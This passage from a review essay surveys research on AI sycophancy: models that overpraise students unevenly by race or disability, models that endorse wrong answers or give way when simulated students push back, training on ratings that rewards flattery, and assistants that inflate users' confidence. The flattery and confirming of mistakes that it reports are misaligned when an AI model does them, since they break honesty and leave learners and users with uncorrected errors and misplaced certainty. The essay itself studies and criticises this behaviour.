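Praise can also depend on who the student is. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compares models' feedback on the same essays when the student is described differently. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts, which could deprive them of corrections they need. The word "powerful" appeared only in feedback to Black students. Dutch teachers showed a similar pattern, giving more inflated praise to pupils from poor families.

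### Agreeing with mistakes

An assistant can also encourage students by telling them that their wrong answers are right. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested how five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families respond when a student suggests an answer. Each model answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions in several versions. In one version, the student suggested nothing, which showed what the model would have answered anyway. In the others, the student asked "Is it…?" about a right or wrong option, or mentioned two options.

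The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% of the questions right when the student suggested no answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by about 8 points in total. When the student made a suggestion, GPT-4o switched to an option the student had mentioned 4% of the time, GPT-4.1 6% and GPT-4.1-nano 19%.

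Arvin worries that such models help students who already know the material while confirming the mistakes of those who don't. The smaller models matter because, as Arvin notes, OpenAI sometimes used them for people without a subscription. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the question. A model that explains its reasoning might confirm fewer of the students' mistakes.

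A newer benchmark, from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), tests whether a tutor keeps correcting a student who pushes back. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 2,268 short conversations with a simulated student about misconceptions in six subjects, including physics and economics. The student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student then used one of three methods to press the model to agree. The table shows how often the model's second reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

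| How the student pressed the tutor | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defended the mistake with advanced terms that didn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Claimed that their notes or teacher agreed | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All conversations | 14.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude failed about equally often overall, but under different kinds of pressure. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude gave way to misplaced technical terms most often when the student sounded unsure, doing so in 27% of those conversations.

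The true rates could be higher. The same two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed, and decided that the tutor had given way in 520. They also checked 98 of the replies that both judges had passed, and found that 10 should have failed. If that share holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, though 98 is a small sample.

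However, the benchmark has no version where the student follows up without pressing for agreement, so some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. The students were also simulated, and nobody measured whether a real student would end up believing the misconception.

### Why models flatter

The usual explanation for AI flattery is that developers train models on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to choose flattering replies, the assistant learns to flatter. Herklotz and colleagues cite evidence from Sharma and colleagues that both human raters and the models trained on their choices favour affirmative replies.

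Raters don't have to value flattery above accuracy for this to happen. Suppose that when two replies are equally flattering, raters choose the accurate one over the mistaken one 70% of the time, because they sometimes miss the mistake. When two replies are equally accurate, they choose the more flattering one 75% of the time. Now they compare a flattering reply that contains a mistake with a plain, correct one. If the two influences are independent, their odds multiply:

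odds of choosing the flattering mistake = (75/25) × (30/70) = 9/7.

The raters therefore choose the flattering mistake about 56% of the time, and training on their choices would reward it. If they chose the accurate reply 80% of the time when both replies were equally flattering, the odds of choosing the flattering mistake would be 3 to 4, or about 43%, and training would favor the plain, correct reply. So flattery should be most common where raters find it hard to check the answer. That could be one reason Vennemeyer and colleagues found so much more excessive praise for moral arguments than for chemistry answers.

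The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, within days of releasing it. LaMontagne writes in *AI Sycophancy* that users found it almost impossible to get the model to disagree with them, and that it would endorse even a risky business idea. According to The Verge, OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update.

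That supports the usual explanation, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, not an experiment, and it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The complaints also suggest that people can like a flattering reply and still dislike constant flattery. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it, but the withdrawal shows that developers have some incentive, at least when the flattery is obvious.

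Models can also become more sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote AI replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, while trying to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warmer models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

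The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. So about 4 of those 11 points seem to come from a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the rest from errors the warmer models would have made anyway. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the 7.4-point average.

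Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so the training process alone doesn't explain the harm. The warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that simply instructing two models to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

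These experiments don't show that a kind assistant has to be inaccurate. The warmer replies used validating language as well as friendly words, so the models may have learned to validate what users said. The training also didn't reward accuracy when a user was sad or mistaken. A developer could add examples in which the assistant comforts and corrects someone in the same reply, but these experiments did not test that.

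### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version, published in February 2025, said models should act like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported. That rule did not prevent the flattery in the GPT-4o update about two months later.

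The same version specified a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default style, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth can make honesty harder to maintain, so a developer who wants both needs to test for both. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

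Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a living document. OpenAI updates it as it collects feedback and finds new cases that need rules, so the line about the sponge may no longer be current policy.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to flatter people and rules out even white lies. Claude may choose which strengths of a weak essay to mention first, but these rules don't allow it to call the essay excellent.

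Some researchers doubt that less flattery is always better. LaMontagne describes an MIT project, still under way in 2026, that distinguishes changing an answer to suit the user from adding flattery or reassurance to it. The team is testing whether the right amount of each depends on the person. For example, a new employee who lacks confidence might make better use of good advice if it came with reassurance, while an experienced manager might prefer the facts alone.

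## Does an agreeable AI make people surer without making them more accurate?

AI assistants sometimes confirm people's mistakes and often overpraise their arguments, so they could make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. Researchers have tested this by instructing some chatbots to agree with people and others to challenge them, then comparing their users. Most of these experiments measured beliefs or decisions within minutes of a conversation, so they can show whether an agreeable AI changed what people thought, but not whether it affected their skills a week later.

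### Surer about politics and about themselves

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reported three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, some with one told to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their opinion on gun control and how certain they were of it.

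The effects were small. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's opinions 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.3 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on how extreme opinions were, although the researchers had expected one.

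Nobody can mark an opinion on gun control right or wrong, so these results can't show whether people became less accurate. But the validating chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about politics can't have made them more intelligent, so the change didn't reflect a gain in ability. It resembles what Moore and Healy call overplacement and is not the same as higher self-efficacy.

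The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether facts or validation produced these effects. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave people facts, while others only validated their views or disagreed with them. People who received facts from the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than those who received them from the disagreeable one, but when the chatbots gave no facts, it made no difference which one people had. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. People also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased, so they probably didn't allow for the facts that were left out.

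*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In the first study, 200 people each discussed three policies, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of these versions. The version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. But people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the one with no special instructions.

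So an ordinary assistant may have little effect on people's political opinions beyond leaving them unchallenged. To find out whether an AI's agreement makes people confident in something false, researchers need questions with right answers.

### How true examples can support a wrong belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that an assistant can make people surer of a mistaken belief just by choosing examples that fit it, without saying anything false or complimenting them.

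Suppose a learner is trying to discover a rule and has narrowed it down to two possibilities, which she thinks are equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 examples. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows those 10 and 10 more. She guesses the narrow rule and tells an assistant, which replies with an example that fits her guess.

She assumes that the assistant picked each example at random from everything the true rule allows. If so, each of the 10 examples that fit both rules had a 1 in 10 chance of being picked if the narrow rule is true, but only a 1 in 20 chance if the broad rule is. Each example that fits her guess therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. Three such examples take the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, and her belief in the narrow rule, which is wrong, rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%.

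If the assistant had ignored her guess and drawn each example at random from all 20, every draw would have had an even chance of breaking the narrow rule. The chance that three draws would expose her mistake is

1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%.

The learner's arithmetic is correct and all the examples are true. Her only error is to assume that the assistant would have chosen examples the same way whatever she had guessed. If she had known it was picking examples to fit the narrow rule, she would have learned nothing from them and stayed at 50%.

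Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about people who update their beliefs correctly but don't know that the assistant is fitting its examples to their guesses. Let p(h | d₀) be the probability that a learner gives to rule h after seeing some initial data, d₀. She picks a guess according to these probabilities, and the assistant gives her a new example, d₁, that fits the guess. Averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might then see,

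average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

On average, the learner's beliefs don't shift, because the assistant samples its examples from those beliefs and each example turns up exactly as often as she already expected. If the assistant drew examples from the true rule instead, her beliefs would gradually shift towards whichever rule best predicted the examples, which is the true one if she has thought of it.

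Of 100 learners in the two-rule case, suppose 50 guess the narrow rule and 50 guess the broad one. After seeing one example, all 50 who guessed the narrow rule give it a 67% probability. Of the 50 who guessed the broad rule, 25 see an example that fits both rules and also give the narrow rule 67%. The other 25 see an example that rules it out and give it 0%. The average probability given to the narrow rule is still 50%.

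But the learners have become surer of their guesses. If they all stick to their first guess, then after three examples those who guessed wrong are 89% sure of the wrong rule, and those who guessed right are on average 89% sure of the right one. Half of them are still wrong, and the two groups can't be told apart by their average confidence.

Whether an agreeable AI makes people surer without making them more accurate depends on the kind of mistake they make. A rule that is too narrow is hard to recognise as wrong because every example of it also fits the true rule. Similarly, a pupil who thinks that multiplying always makes numbers bigger will find that 3 × 4 and 5 × 6 both support her belief, and she will discover her mistake only if someone shows her a case such as 8 × ½. If most examples contradicted her belief, an assistant could not support it for long without saying something false.

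### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets of three numbers, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people who see 2-4-6 tend to guess narrower rules such as "goes up by 2".

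The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different people. The table shows the results for four of the five groups.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about which numbers to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
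| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. Random even numbers worked better than numbers chosen to disprove people's guesses, perhaps because the random ones were more varied. A sequence such as 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by 2" but still fits "goes up in equal steps".

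More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but this can't explain the difference. Even if a sixth of the group had dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the success rate would still have been about 25%. The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker. Success rates did not differ significantly between people shown numbers that fitted their guess and people shown numbers that broke it (p = .143).

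Most of people's overconfidence was there from the start. Confidence in the random group fell by an average of 57 points, so it must have begun at 57 or higher. Everyone gave their first rating after seeing the same three numbers, and the groups were assigned at random, so people with the ordinary chatbot probably began at about the same level. They would then have finished at about 62 or higher, although only 6% of them were right. The chatbot added only about 5 points, and the main harm was that it didn't show people anything to reduce the overconfidence they already had.

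In the remaining group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. Of these people, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot. With about 100 people in each group, the difference is around six people and could easily be chance. But there is no sign that adding flattery made people less likely to find the rule.

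Everyone in the experiment worked on the puzzle with a chatbot, so the results don't show that people would have done better alone. They do show that ordinary GPT-5.1 chose less useful examples than a random list would have provided.

### An agreeable chatbot that improved decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison with no chatbot, and their results are more favourable to AI. They gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owed. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away or after about three minutes with one of two chatbots, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone did all three, on different decisions.

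The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The ordinary chatbot was also more flattering than critical on all 30 decisions. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, it was about as sycophantic as the average model.

An ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version did not significantly move them closer together or further apart. Before seeing the results, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

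Seven of the 30 decisions had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. They also asked people how certain they were that they had made the best choice. The table shows each chatbot's effect on accuracy and certainty compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations, after adjusting for differences between people and decisions.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | p-value for the difference |
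|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error (correct answer exists) | 0.12 | 0.04 | .093 |
| Rise in certainty (correct answer exists) | 0.14 | 0.17 | .537 |
| Rise in certainty (no correct answer) | 0.12 | 0.19 | below .001 |

The ordinary chatbot therefore made people both surer and more accurate. It is less clear whether it improved their calibration, because certainty and error were measured in different units. If people were already overconfident, they may have become more so even as their accuracy improved.

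The more sycophantic chatbot may have made people surer while helping them less, but the evidence is weak. On decisions with a correct answer, it reduced error less and raised certainty more than the ordinary chatbot, but neither difference was statistically significant. Without the adjustment, the reductions in error were almost the same (0.12 and 0.10, p = .541). The sycophantic chatbot clearly raised certainty more only on decisions without a correct answer, where there is no way to tell whether the certainty was justified.

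Another result is stronger evidence that the extra sycophancy made people surer of their first leanings, even though it hardly changed what they decided. The researchers asked people how sure they were that the best decision lay in the direction they had first leaned. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on it.

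### Why the two experiments disagree

These experiments disagree less than they seem to, partly because the researchers compared chatbots against different baselines. Batista and Griffiths tested an ordinary chatbot against a random sample of facts, while Conlon and Schwardmann tested one against no advice. The same chatbot could easily be worse than a random sample of facts and better than no advice.

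The experiments also differed in how much of people's information came from the chatbot. In the number puzzle, the only evidence people had after 2-4-6 was the numbers the chatbot showed them. If those numbers all fitted a wrong guess, people couldn't discover the mistake. In the decision experiment, people had already read a full description of the problem, and 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against their leaning. People may learn more from an objection they hadn't thought of than from another argument for what they already believe, so a minority of objections could still improve their decisions.

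Conlon and Schwardmann favour this explanation, and some of their results support it. Chatbots made people's decisions converge less when supporting considerations were a larger share of what the chatbot raised. The benefit also didn't seem to come simply from spending longer on the decision, because it was no larger for decisions people thought about for longer.

An agreeable assistant is more dangerous to a student when it is her only source of evidence. If she believes that multiplication always makes numbers bigger, she may learn otherwise from the fractions in her textbook, even if the assistant doesn't correct her. But if she asks the assistant for all her examples, she may never see a counterexample such as 8 × ½ = 4.

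The improvement in accuracy also reflects assisted performance, because people made each decision right after getting advice on it. They might have learned how to work out a tax bill, or just copied a figure they could not have reached alone.

### When learners bring their mistakes to the chatbot

Beginners make more mistakes than experts, so an assistant that agrees with them can do them more harm. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to improve two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. One error was a dataset with ten times as many people from one income group as from the other. For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with a chatbot's help.

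Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the researchers told only the agreeable one to be sycophantic. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly better than doing nothing.

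Students in both conditions asked questions containing misconceptions at similar rates and relied on the chatbots' advice to a similar degree. With the agreeable chatbot, though, they spent more of their time following wrong or irrelevant advice. One student received code that confirmed a mistaken idea, then spent several exchanges trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

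The researchers also had students rate how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false, before and after using each chatbot. Students became less sure of their mistaken beliefs or changed their minds after using the corrective chatbot, but there was no significant change after they used the agreeable one. So the agreeable chatbot doesn't seem to have made students much surer of their mistakes. As in the number puzzle, the harm came mostly from the chatbot's failure to correct confidence that students already had.

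The number of statements students judged correctly, out of 12, did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but their confidence in the right answers differed. This is closer to a measure of competence than the state of the program is, but it covers beliefs about a program the students had just worked on. The study did not test whether they could fix a new faulty program alone a week later.

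Only 7 of the 24 students noticed a difference related to sycophancy, and on average the students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves, thinking they had asked the agreeable chatbot poor questions. The students were partly aware of the results, though, because they thought their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot.

The gap between 49% and 5% probably overstates the harm of using an ordinary assistant. The researchers had told the agreeable chatbot to agree, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude gave way to simulated students in only about 14% of the conversations that Kasneci and Kasneci studied. The corrective chatbot also had unusual help, because another model had compared the students' beliefs with the solutions and identified their errors for it. The study was also small, and the benefit varied widely between students.

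Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a chatbot that nobody had told to agree with users. They asked 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Participants made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking, which the researchers compared with experts' rankings.

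GPT-4o gave worse advice to people who began with worse rankings. For every four extra poor choices in a person's first ranking, its recommendations contained about one more poor choice. When it repeated a larger share of someone's mistakes, that person's final answer tended to be worse.

These are correlations, so the repeated mistakes may not have caused all the harm. People who knew less may also have asked vaguer questions or ignored good suggestions. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may repeat items simply because they appear in the conversation, not because it tends to please the user. The effect on the user could be the same either way. The researchers didn't measure confidence, so we can't tell whether people became surer of their mistakes when the AI repeated them.

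Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed everyone a short video that included a warning about sycophancy. Some people then learned specific ways to avoid it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of their questions and asking for criticism, while the rest received general advice on writing prompts. The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to put people's wrong choices in exactly the same positions, but did not significantly reduce how many of those choices GPT-4o repeated. Knowing about sycophancy may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

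### Are selective facts worse than warm words?

These experiments suggest that an agreeable AI misleads people mainly through what it leaves out, and less through its compliments. In the political experiments, agreeable chatbots made opinions more extreme than disagreeable ones did only when the chatbots supplied facts. In the number puzzle, the flattering chatbot did no worse than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues also found that a friendlier tone did not significantly change how much an AI's endorsement convinced people they were in the right.

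The debugging experiment is also consistent with this view. Bo and colleagues varied the chatbot's agreement, not its flattery. Their example of a reply from the corrective chatbot begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". The compliment is inflated, since the idea was wrong, but the student still receives the correction.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the two influences by checking which features of a conversation predicted that people would follow their first leaning. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor, with an estimate of 0.30, followed by agreement at 0.13 and flattery at 0.04. In conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot, however, the estimate for flattery was 0.14, about half that for supporting arguments. Flattery may therefore have little influence unless it is heavy. The researchers did not vary flattery and arguments separately, so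 these figures don't show which one changed people's minds.

In another study, frequent praise did not make people surer. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analysed conversations from a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to a GPT-4o agent, and others answered nearly identical questions in writing. The agent was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its replies and almost never challenged them.

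In the larger of the trial's two samples, people who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who wrote their answers. The amount of flattery people received had no detectable link with any outcome. The people the agent pressed most often to decide ended up with the most doubt. But the researchers did not assign praise at random, and its effect would be hard to detect if nearly everyone received a lot of it. The outcomes also measured people's commitment to their plans, not their ability to carry them out.

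Bandura expected persuasion to depend on how much people trust the speaker, so praise might be more persuasive from an assistant that knows the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered their earlier conversations, another had information about them from a survey, and a third had no personal information. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. This gives little reason to think that a few days of personalisation would make an assistant's praise much more convincing, but the study did not vary the praise.

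Even if warm words don't mislead people much, they could affect which assistant people choose. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. The results probably differ because people dislike being challenged but don't want extra flattery. Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern within a single study. People rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the sycophantic ones no higher than the ordinary one. People may therefore leave an assistant that only corrects them for one that doesn't point out their mistakes.

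The distinction between facts and warm words also disappears when people ask about their own work. If a student asks whether her essay is good, "excellent" is both a compliment and an answer, and if the essay is weak, that answer is false.

Naveed and Fain tested feedback of this kind in their second study. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. One of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini then commented on each draft at least twice, without rewriting it, and the writers revised their emails. An AI grader that didn't know which version each writer had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

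Flattery therefore did no obvious harm here, though with about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The task may also have been too easy for flattery to matter, because most adults already know how to complain about receiving the wrong headphones. All four versions of the assistant had instructions to give feedback on the writing, so even the sycophantic ones may have offered useful suggestions. Praise for a first draft might still make people take less care over their next complaint, but the study didn't ask participants to write a third email without the assistant, so it couldn't test this.

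## Can AI help inflate confidence without any praise?

An assistant could make people overconfident just by helping them. Suppose a student works through ten statistics problems with an assistant that never compliments her but shows her the next step whenever she gets stuck. She gets all ten right. Her success may feel like what Bandura called mastery experience, even though the assistant did part of the work. If she takes full credit, she will expect to do well on an exam where she can't ask for the next step.

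She might instead credit the assistant, a possibility Bandura recognised, and then her belief in her own ability needn't rise. Researchers who study encouragement need to know which of these happens, because if users of a flattering assistant are more overconfident than people who worked alone, the help alone could be the cause.

### Twenty law-school questions

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside the questions on the screen. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question.

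People using ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average. The study had no group working without AI, so the researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions alone in an earlier study and averaged 9.5. ChatGPT by itself averaged 13.7. The people using it thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of about 3.5, which the researchers round to 4. They were also nearly as sure of their wrong answers (77 on a scale from 0 to 100) as of their right ones (82).

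The second study, with 452 people, included a group who worked alone. The researchers also promised everyone a 50-pence bonus for an accurate estimate of their score.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first study | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| With ChatGPT, second study | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Alone, second study | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who worked alone overestimated their scores by as much as people with ChatGPT did. In the second study, having ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so they seem to have judged fairly well how much it helped. Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, doesn't mention that the group without AI also overestimated their scores.

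ChatGPT may still have added some overconfidence. On Moore and Healy's account, people overestimate themselves more when they do badly on a test, so the group working alone should have overestimated more than the group with ChatGPT. The two groups overestimated equally, possibly because ChatGPT's help added enough overconfidence to cancel the expected difference, but we can't tell from this study.

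*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which people's belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points on the hardest problems. The pilot had no comparison group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from the AI.

### Why did people who knew more about AI judge themselves worse?

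In both studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. They scored no better than others but gave higher estimates. One might expect the opposite, since someone who understands how language models work should know that the models make mistakes.

The correlation was only about 0.2, so differences in reported understanding account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People also rated their own understanding, and someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may also overrate her test score. The questionnaire covered two other kinds of AI knowledge, the ability to appraise AI critically and the ability to use it in practice. Of the four correlations between these and overestimation, only one was statistically significant. One researcher's conclusion in the university's announcement, that "higher AI literacy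 brings more overconfidence", therefore seems too strong.

Fernandes and colleagues also concluded that AI removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do worst on a test to overestimate their scores the most. The pattern still appeared in the raw scores of the first study, where the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. They based their conclusion on a statistical model. A general tendency to overestimate was enough to explain the pattern among people with ChatGPT, but explaining it among people working alone also required assuming that they were poor at judging their own skill.

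### What people thought they could do alone

All these estimates concern assisted performance. The researchers asked people how many questions they had solved "using the AI", and someone who answers 17 isn't claiming she could have solved 17 by herself. The overestimates therefore don't show that anyone misjudged their unaided skill.

In the first study, though, the researchers also asked how many questions people thought they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test. That was probably about two points too high, since people working alone averaged 9.5. But people did not think any better of their own reasoning after answering 20 questions with ChatGPT and believing most of the answers were right.

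One reason may be that many of them did little of the reasoning. About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, and people who do that presumably know that ChatGPT solved the problem. The statistics student who did half of each problem herself has more reason to take credit.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that offered guidance and gave full answers only on request. Everyone then predicted their score on a six-question test and took it without AI. Those who used the ordinary version of the assistant got 77% of the practice problems right, compared with 68% for people practising alone, but did slightly worse on the test (62% against 65%).

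On average, every group predicted lower test scores than it got, and the accuracy of the predictions did not differ significantly between groups. If people with the assistant had mistaken their success in practice for their own skill, they should have predicted higher scores. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people make that mistake. However, the participants knew in advance that they would take the test without AI, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem. Nearly a third of the people with the ordinary assistant never used it. Someone who uses an assistant heavily for months without such reminders could be more likely to overestimate their own skill.

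Studies of self-efficacy have found mixed results. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026) cites one study in which students who used ChatGPT had lower self-efficacy for programming and another in which students who used it had higher self-efficacy for problem-solving.

### Earlier experiments with internet search

Research on search engines gives more reason for concern. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people look up answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics. The difference remained when both groups read the same explanation, so it didn't come simply from learning more.

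Eliseev and Marsh replicated the effect in 2023. In experiments Adrian Ward published in 2021, people who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions also expected to do better on a later quiz without it. Fernandes and colleagues didn't find this false belief about unaided ability.

Perhaps people lose track of where an answer came from more easily when they find it themselves on a web page than when a chatbot gives it to them. If so, the danger of inflated confidence may grow as AI answers become a routine part of searching and writing, but that is a guess.

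### Catching confidence from an AI

An assistant can also change how confident people are by showing how confident it is. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 participants to predict other people's incomes in three rounds of 40 decisions. Participants worked alone in the first round, with an AI that stated its confidence in the second, and alone again in the third. The AI advised some participants, worked as an equal partner with others, and made the decisions under the supervision of the rest.

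People's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's during the second round, and the effect persisted when they went back to working alone. It was weaker among people who learned after each decision whether they had been right.

Suppose someone is right 65% of the time and is, on average, 65% sure. She works with an AI that is usually 85% sure, and her confidence moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's. She is now 70% sure but still right 65% of the time, so she has become overconfident without any praise. If she had started out only 55% sure, the same influence would have raised her confidence to 62.5%, which is closer to her actual accuracy. An AI that expressed more doubt than she felt could make her less sure.

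Compared with the law-school studies, this is better evidence that an AI can change people's confidence in their own work, because the change carried over to decisions they made alone. It isn't clear how far the finding applies to chatbots, because Li and colleagues tested stated percentages, which chatbots seldom give. A confident tone might have the same effect.

### Learning a coding library with AI

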